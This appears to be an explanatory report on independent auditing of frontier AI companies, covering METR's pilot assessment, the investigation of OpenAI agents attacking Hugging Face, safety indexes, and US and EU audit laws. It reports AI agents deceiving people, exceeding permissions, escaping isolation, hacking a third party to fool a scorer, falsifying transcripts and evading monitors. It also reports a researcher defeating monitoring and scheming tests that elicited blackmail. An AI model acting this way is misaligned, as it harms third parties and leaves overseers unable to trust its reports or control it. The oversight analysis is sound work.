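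METR organised its evidence under means, motive and opportunity, as in a criminal investigation. It judged the agents' means with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

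AI agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or make it look finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

As for opportunity, the companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of bad behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat its monitoring, and disabled or fooled parts of it with modest effort. METR thought that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they would have to do their planning where the monitors could see it.

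METR concluded that agents at these companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment. The word "plausibly", like Anthropic's "low", does not specify a probability. METR also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

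### What the companies could remove

None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report, which was a clear improvement on the terms of 2025. But METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability". A company could remove any unpublished information about itself, and METR told readers about a cut only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting details that supported the main claims were removed without telling readers. The companies also saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

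Companies could also withdraw without a public announcement at any time before they approved the use of their information. If, hypothetically, six companies had joined and the two with the worst private reports had left, readers would have seen a report on the other four without knowing that any were missing. Drug companies create the same problem when they publish only their successful trials. Nothing suggests that a company withdrew from METR's pilot, but under its terms, readers would not know if one had.

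METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it disclosed that this had affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as which cuts to resist. It had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It still stood by its conclusions.

The progress report, which METR wrote partly for its donors, describes the pilot as the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far and does not mention that companies could withdraw silently. METR's standard policy is to take no payment from companies for independent assessments, so it relies on donors. This removes one conflict of interest but introduces a weaker one, since donors who worry about AI may give more to an organisation that finds cause for concern.

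### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. It had intended to keep them fully isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software.

On 28 July, METR published a proposal for outside investigations of such incidents. The next evening, two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, began work at OpenAI's offices. Their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on 26 August. OpenAI did not pay them, but gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

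The investigators had planned to stay for two days. After pointing out gaps in what OpenAI had given them, they came back twice, for six days in all. They received a fuller set of records on the last visit and ended up with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and its own investigation and planned repairs were outside their scope. They could therefore describe how the agents had behaved but could not assess whether the company had responded well.

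The report by METR and Redwood made the incident look much larger and changed the explanation for it. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the 700 attackers with the one or two previously believed to be involved. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported in July that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR and Redwood concluded that they broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Hiding the answers more carefully would not stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer.

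OpenAI revealed some of the new information itself at the Black Hat security conference, while the investigation was under way. It also published its own report, which drew partly on METR and Redwood's work, on the same day as theirs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report beforehand or check its claims. After both reports were out, Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

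Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, an unusual weakness in the evidence. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

OpenAI could remove any unpublished information except the general scope and terms of the work. The private report had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public one, to protect its intellectual property. The investigators also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing from the company. They said that, apart from the cuts they had noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

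The investigators also wrote that they knew while drafting their report that it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. One of them was blunter in a personal essay for the AI blog Planned Obsolescence. The essay's subtitle called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. People usually write more freely in an essay than in a joint report, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI weakened the report.

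OpenAI invited outsiders back. According to METR's *Updates* (2026), one employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring agents, and on 22 October they reported several new vulnerabilities.

### An assessor paid by the state

The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is a government body, so it does not need fees from the companies or gifts from donors. But it still needs the companies' permission. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI describes its agreements with the institute and its American counterpart as voluntary.

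In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers early versions of o3, a model it released in 2025, as well as the final candidates for release. It said the testers included the British and American government institutes, METR and two private groups. OpenAI wrote that it reported the testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so it decided what the cards would include. The government institutes were publicly funded and did not depend on OpenAI for money, but OpenAI could still refuse them access.

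Companies have some good reasons to limit access. Testers often need a model without its usual safeguards. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test.

The British institute has also criticised other assessors. In July 2025 it examined tests for "scheming", which check whether a model will secretly work against people. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes its complaint that many of these tests rely on "anecdotal evidence" and lack control conditions. In a well-known example, Anthropic's researchers had repeatedly adjusted a fictional situation until a model tried blackmail. Researchers who run such tests replied that extreme cases can reveal real dangers, even if they don't show how a model will normally behave.

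This criticism shows that assessors can overstate a danger as well as understate it. It also suited people who thought the fears were exaggerated, and Donald Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, used it to accuse researchers of chasing headlines. Even an assessor with complete freedom would have trouble predicting how a model will behave in ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about other situations.

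### Grades from published documents

Assessors who work mainly from public documents don't have to protect their access. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June, including completed surveys from five of the companies. It chose seven experts to grade each area using their own weighting, then averaged their marks on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

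| Company | Average mark | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

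The letter grades make some differences look larger than they are. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C since the previous edition, but a C+ requires 2.3, so it missed that grade by only 0.02. If all seven experts' marks counted equally, one of them could have restored the higher grade by raising OpenAI's overall mark by:

0.02 × 7 = 0.14

That is less than half the gap between adjacent grades. The institute keeps individual marks confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts broadly agreed.

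The companies did not choose the experts or edit the grades, but the institute is not neutral. It campaigns against AI risks, and its indicators include whether a company answered its survey and endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Some of the experts also campaign, including David Krueger, a former research director at the UK AI Security Institute who started a well-known public statement on AI risk. Readers can still examine the evidence and recommendations behind the grades.

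SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, assessed only what companies had promised. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria drawn from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they published supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Readers can therefore check each score against the framework, but they cannot check much of METR's evidence because it is confidential.

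Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because of the standard used, since AI companies have had much less time than airlines or nuclear operators to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated that a company would score 51%, almost three times the median, if it adopted the best practice already in use at any of the companies on every criterion.

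All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, the limit that Kent wanted society to set in advance. Scores for independent oversight were also low. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero.

Scores like these can't show whether a company keeps its promises. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, so a cautious company that writes little down would score badly. A company could also earn marks for a procedure that its staff ignore. An assessor needs access to the company's internal workings to find out whether staff follow its procedures.

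### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. He wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon pledged to do the same.

Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, evaluators had argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Anthropic said the payment was necessary because the work was urgent, but that the money should eventually come from a shared fund or governments.

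Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that on 5 October, despite the promise of editorial freedom, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that the account did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval of whole reports.

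By 15 October, Anthropic had offered METR much better terms. Six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic could require narrow redactions but could not veto findings, and METR could publicly object to a redaction without revealing what had been removed.

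An assessor who has seen the text a company removed from its report can tell readers whether the missing text matters. For a March 2026 review, METR read the complete version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, then judged Anthropic's reasons for the cuts.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of "deep access", but each group has a limited task. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's arrangements, including one with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit.

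| Company | Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No veto, but narrow redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | Needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty | Models' abilities, behaviour and safeguards | At an early stage, with less access than METR |
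| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against the company | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | METR sets priorities within that run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The company's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

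Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed these projects but argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. Assessors can't read the staff's internal messages, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

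Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

### Do invited assessors soften their findings?

A company that dislikes a report can invite someone else next time. As a reader of METR's pilot report put it, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." The best evidence for this worry is METR's own admission that it left out some unflattering claims and let the fear of deterring companies affect its judgement. As far as anyone knows, it didn't invent or suppress a main conclusion.

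How serious this is depends on what METR omitted. Any careful author would cut a claim that was weakly supported and barely relevant. The omission would show bias if METR kept equally weak claims that made the companies look good, and outsiders can't check whether it did.

A company's employees may also become more cautious. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and that two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the three wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If employees stop talking, evaluators may learn less even if they are free to publish.

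There is also good evidence that invited assessors can be tough. METR reported weaknesses in the monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its joint report with Redwood made the Hugging Face attack look far worse than people had thought. OpenAI responded to complaints about missing data by providing more. The terms have also improved, since OpenAI had full approval in 2025 but Anthropic had no veto a year later. This suggests that companies don't invite METR only to hear good news.

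METR is not short of money either. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so the $400,000 of free computing for the Hugging Face investigation amounted to:

$400,000 ÷ $71,000,000 ≈ 0.6%

Developers can influence outside assessors much more through access than through money. METR can pay its staff with donations, but it needs OpenAI's permission to examine OpenAI's unreleased models. METR also publishes some of its work too late to affect a decision. Its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report appeared on 20 October and 5 November, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, though METR had tested that model separately before its release.

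Economists measured how much the auditors in Gujarat softened their findings, but nobody has done the same for AI assessors. METR and the four companies in its pilot could measure part of this by counting the unfavourable findings that appear in the private reports but not in the public version. That count would miss anything METR's staff had already decided not to write down.

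## Laws and proposals for independent AI audits and numerical risk limits

METR examines an AI company only with the company's permission, but a law can require an outside audit. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require one, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described its act as the only AI law in the country that does so. California has since passed rules for auditors but does not require companies to hire one. A bill in Congress would go further than either state. In all three schemes, however, the company chooses its auditor.

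### The yearly audit in Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July. From 1 January 2028, companies must hire an outside auditor every year if they have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. The company and its auditor can't have a financial interest in each other. The company may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

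The auditor checks whether the company has obeyed one section of the act, which requires it to publish and follow a safety framework and report on each new model. The company still writes the framework and picks the thresholds, so an auditor could find full compliance with a framework that allows far too much risk. In the dispute over xAI's coding model, an Illinois auditor would have had to decide whether the company's limit on lying covered the model, but not whether the limit was sensible.

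This kind of audit is better suited to disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, which was about whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal records could have judged this independently. But with a yearly audit, the judgment might have come many months after the release.

The company must publish the auditor's report within 30 days. It may first remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but it must describe and justify what it removes. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and the company may make the same redactions if they request the report. The officials who would punish a violation may therefore know less about it than the auditor does.

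A bad audit doesn't stop a company from releasing a model. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including failures to follow the framework. For the smallest company covered, the higher fine would be:

$3,000,000 ÷ $500,000,000 = 0.6% of a year's revenue

For OpenAI or Google it would be a far smaller share, and the bad publicity would probably cost them more.

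### California's voluntary verifiers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. The first (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until 2028 to work out how to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven skill in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one, and Sen. McNerney's office, which sponsored the bill, calls the framework voluntary. A verifier may charge market rates but must stay free of the client's control. The agency must also take advice from working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will help shape the standards for their auditors.

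The second law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must be on a public register. Auditors may not review their own work, and an audit firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a role relevant to the subject of the audit.

The rule for people moving the other way, from auditor to client, is weaker. Under the signed law, an auditor may not look for a job with the client during the audit but may apply as soon as it ends. The earlier drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) would also have barred auditors from joining the client for 12 months afterwards. Someone who hopes to work at an AI company has a reason to please it, and payment records don't show that interest.

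### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four others. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees the same day. As of September, the page listed no further action.

The bill would create two checks. The first is a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Under the second, a company would have to retain a verifier, licensed by the Department of Commerce, to judge whether its framework and safeguards were adequate, which the Illinois auditor does not judge. This second check would apply only to companies that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

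The verifier would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the department and the company at the same time. The company would have 14 days to explain how it planned to address them, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the plan was adequate. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to report that within seven days. The company would face fines for failing to respond, but not directly for rejecting the advice. The department could make rules about when corrective action was mandatory.

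A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model, even if the company was using it only internally. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Violating an order could cost a company $10 million a day. A bad audit could take a model out of use under this proposal, whereas in Illinois it leads at most to a fine. But the Secretary, a political appointee, could ignore the verifier.

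The bill would also override the audit requirement in Illinois, which is based on a company's revenue. The bill's own compliance audit covers only companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue and $900 million in AI spending would therefore probably not face any compulsory audit.

### Europe and the White House accord

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires companies to evaluate any general-purpose model that poses what the act calls systemic risk, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. Companies may sign the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the act. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test any model that poses systemic risk, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none.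 A public call lasting 20 working days counts as a reasonable search. If a company finds none, it can go ahead without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment.

The act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Of these schemes, this comes closest to independent review, because the developer doesn't choose the experts. But the Commission can evaluate a model only in certain circumstances, such as when the company's documents aren't enough to determine whether it has complied. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or recall a model.

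In the United States, the White House chose a voluntary approach. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had signed an accord on "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is not enforceable in court, so a company that ignored its auditor's findings would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty under the accord.

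| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor judges | What a bad finding can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The company | The company | Whether the company followed the act and its own framework | Publication and fines |
| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants one | The company | The risks of a system or model | Nothing automatic, but a court may consider it |
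| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The company | The company | Whether the company followed its own framework | Publication and fines |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | The company | Presumably the company | Whether the safeguards are adequate | Corrective action or a suspended model |
| EU code of practice | The company | Usually the company | The dangers of a model | A change in the company's own risk assessment |
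| EU Commission's evaluation | The Commission | Presumably the Commission | Compliance, or the dangers of a model | Fines, restrictions or a recall |

### How deep should an audit go?

Independent audits can differ greatly in what they can detect. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal published in January 2026, therefore grades audits on four assurance levels. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely on much of what the company tells them. At the highest, they check continuously, with enough access to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive them. Publishing the level would let readers judge how much to trust a clean report. METR's pilot study of four companies, for instance, gave outsiders unusual access, but a company could still have withdrawn without readers knowing.

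The proposal's safeguards for independence include limits on an auditor's financial dependence on its client and cooling-off periods for people who move between the two. AB 1405 had included a cooling-off period for auditors who join a client, but California's legislators removed it.

AI companies could also do some of the checking internally. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Jonas Schuett argued for a team independent of senior management that reports directly to the board. Companies in other industries often have one. The team would test whether the company's risk management worked, give the board a view of the danger that hadn't passed through the executives, and give staff somewhere to take their concerns. Judging by the scores that Stelling and colleagues gave, many AI companies have no such team.

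An internal audit team has one advantage over an Illinois auditor, who comes once a year, because it can examine a model before anyone decides to release it. But it can't provide independent review, since its members work for the developer and may own shares in it. Schuett accepted that senior management might capture the team, and that its value would depend on whether its members could recognise bad practice. The board that the team reports to also has an interest in the company's success. Internal audit is more useful when executives don't hear about problems than when they hear about them and go ahead anyway.

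### Paid by the company they audit

Fathom campaigns for the FRONTIER Act's approach. Andrew Freedman, who runs it, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Gujarat also had a competitive market for auditors, but audits there improved only after economists changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

The FRONTIER Act would adopt part of that remedy. The department could order another assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, much like the repeat readings in Gujarat. The department would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had already identified the problem and recommended a proper fix. This would give verifiers a strong reason not to be lenient, but it might also encourage them to recommend every fix they can think of to avoid blame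 later.

The bill leaves the company's choice of verifier alone, and the small number of clients makes that choice matter more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies are large enough to need a verifier and three organisations hold licences. If the companies spread their business evenly and pay the same fee, each verifier has on average 5/3 clients, and one client provides:

1 ÷ (5/3) = 60% of its income from this work

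A limit on financial dependence could work in such a market only if the verifiers had other customers. A large consulting firm would have many, but it might also sell other services to the AI companies. Critics objected to Anthropic's choice of Faculty for a similar reason.

Congress could remove much of the conflict of interest by requiring the companies to pay a levy into a common fund for verifiers and letting the department assign the verifiers at random. Companies would object to opening their most valuable secrets to someone they hadn't chosen, though banks already do so for their examiners.

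### Too few experts, too many secrets

According to Citizen Portal's account of a hearing on AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce said the bill was premature because no objective standards existed for judging AI auditors. Businesses that don't want regulation have a reason to make this argument, but the EU's exception for companies that can't find an evaluator suggests that regulators also worry about a shortage of evaluators.

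The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act allowed for the shortage in several ways. Verifiers could subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for it. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report annually on the number of verifiers and their independence from the industry. Companies would not need a verifier until a year after the department had licensed one that could take on a client, so the duty would never begin if nobody qualified.

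Strict conflict-of-interest rules worsen the shortage of auditors, because many people who know how to test a frontier model learned at a frontier AI company. California's compromise, which bars only people who recently had a material role in the matter under audit, seems reasonable.

The companies have a legitimate reason to worry about secrecy, because a thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it without safeguards. In June, when an earlier draft of the federal bill was circulating, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements.

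Illinois lets a company require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or keep copies. Working on the premises protects the model weights and barely hinders the audit. A ban on notes is harder to justify, because an auditor with no record of the evidence will struggle to support a finding that the company disputes. The FRONTIER Act would be stricter with companies that need a licensed verifier. The security rules they set for the verifier would have to be "narrowly tailored", the verifier would have to report any important limit on its access, and officials could read the whole report and challenge excessive cuts to the public version.

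### Approval as a legal shield

The first version of SB 813 would have given developers some legal protection in return for an audit by a private organisation of their choice. The versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that if a private body had certified a model and the model then injured someone, a court would have had to presume that the developer had taken reasonable care. The victim could still have won, but only by producing evidence to overturn the presumption. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, the attorney general could not have modified the certifying body's plan under that version.

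Legislators removed the presumption. Under the signed law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so either the developer or the victim can cite an audit that helps their case. This is fairer to victims, but the audits are voluntary, and without the presumption developers may have little reason to order one that could be used against them.

The FRONTIER Act would instead protect the verifier from lawsuits. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury that resulted from wilful misconduct. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had followed the rules would not be liable. Without some protection, few organisations might accept a job in which one mistake could bankrupt them. But this protection is hard to reconcile with Freedman's promise of verifiers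 who are accountable for real-world outcomes, since a merely careless verifier could lose its licence but would owe the victims nothing.

### A size of disaster without a probability

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors both define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. They require the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but don't specify a probability, so the phrase could describe one chance in ten or one in 10,000.

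For the largest disasters, the probability matters most. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive means:

1/1,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

A chance of about 6 in a billion of killing everyone would mean about 50 expected deaths. By Kent's reasoning about colliders, a risk would have to be even smaller than that to be negligible.

The FRONTIER Act does contain a standard for acceptable risk. A company's safeguards must be good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of both. This is close to Posner's way of judging colliders, and it means that the permitted risk rises with the expected benefit. Suppose a verifier accepted that a model would save a million lives through medical research, and counted only lives. The model would pass as long as its chance of killing everyone was below:

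1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 8,000

If the verifier expected 100 million lives to be saved, the limit would rise to 1 in 80. Most people would surely not accept a 1-in-80 chance of extinction, even to save that many lives. The standard also gives developers a reason to exaggerate what their models will do for medicine, and they know more about this than anyone else.

### Turning a risk limit into a test

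In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared two kinds of limit. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known weapon. A risk threshold directly sets the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. They considered risk thresholds more principled but much harder to apply, because nobody could estimate the risks reliably. They therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the latter to make decisions.

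An invented example shows how this might work. Suppose a government will accept at most 10 expected deaths a year from biological attacks made possible by a model, and that a successful attack would kill a million people. The yearly probability of a successful attack must then stay below:

10 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 in 100,000

If 100 groups a year would try, each must have less than about a one-in-10-million chance of succeeding because of the model. Evaluators would then work out which abilities could raise a group's chances above that level and test the model for them. A laboratory can do that testing. The weak point is the assumption of 100 groups, because nobody knows the real number and a developer could make its model pass by assuming ten.

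Koessler and her co-authors thought regulators had the most legitimacy to set a risk threshold, much as Kent wanted society to set the limit for colliders. So far, companies have mostly set their own. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 of them promised to state the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable, but each company could choose that point itself. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Deepika Raman and colleagues (2025) proposed outside thresholds for eight kinds of risk. They recommended "good, not perfect" limits, because if regulators waited for better data, the harm could happen before the limits were set.

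### The "Compton constant"

In 2025 Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who had helped to correct the collider bounds in 2005, and three of his students proposed the "Compton constant", the probability that an extremely powerful AI would escape human control. Tegmark told *The Guardian* that AI companies had to calculate this percentage rather than just feel good about the risk, and that governments might agree to act if several companies reached similar answers.

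In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), the students and Tegmark had tried to measure one part of the problem by having language models play games in which a weaker model tried to supervise or catch out a stronger one. They rated the models the way chess players are rated, where a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91%. With a gap of that size, the weaker side succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debating game but only about 10% when looking for a hidden flaw in computer code.

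Tegmark put the Compton constant for a race to build superhuman AI above 90%. The constant is named after Compton, and Bethe thought Compton had made up his own number off the top of his head. The games don't establish Tegmark's figure. They are weak evidence of how often a real model would try to defeat its supervisors, because the stronger player was trying to win, and companies have other means of control besides a weaker model. Tegmark is also president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against such a race, so he has his own interest in a high figure.

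### Why nature gives no bound for AI

Collider physicists could appeal to billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions. There is no natural record of frontier AI models, and the companies' own record is short. If every past model had been an equally good guide to the next one, showing with 95% confidence that the risk per release was below one in a million would take about:

3 ÷ (1/1,000,000) = 3,000,000 safe releases

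The assumption is also false. Companies release new models because the models can do things the old ones couldn't. Unlike a cosmic ray hitting the Moon, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better during the test. Much of the danger also depends on what people choose to do with the model, and terrorists can change their plans when a safeguard blocks them.

Risk estimates rest on judgement, and they vary enormously. Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. A 5% chance of extinction alone would mean 400 million expected deaths. These are opinions about AI in general, not measurements of any one model, and researchers who build AI have no special skill at forecasting, but 5% is 50,000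 times higher than one in a million.

### What a limit could still do

That gap is the best reason to set a limit despite the uncertainty. A regulator doesn't need a precise estimate to notice that a company's own experts think the risk is thousands of times too high. If the law put the burden of proof on the developer, the company would have to explain why those experts were wrong, whereas now it can call the risk "low" without explanation.

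A limit would also tempt developers to produce estimates that meet it, so the people who estimate the risk would need to be independent of the company and free to report that they can't support any number. Under a strict limit, such a report would count against the release. Developers could fairly complain that no new technology can pass this test at first. The dispute would then be about how much risk the benefits justify, and elected officials are better placed to settle that than a company or its auditor.

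For everyday decisions, a regulator might get further by limiting things that auditors can count. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company's AI agents carry out a million tasks a day, attempt something forbidden in one task out of 10,000, and get past the monitoring system in one attempt out of 100. The number of undetected violations would be:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 a day

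A limit of one a year would require the company to make its agents or its monitoring 365 times better. An auditor could test the monitoring by planting violations and counting how many go undetected, as METR's staff have begun to do.
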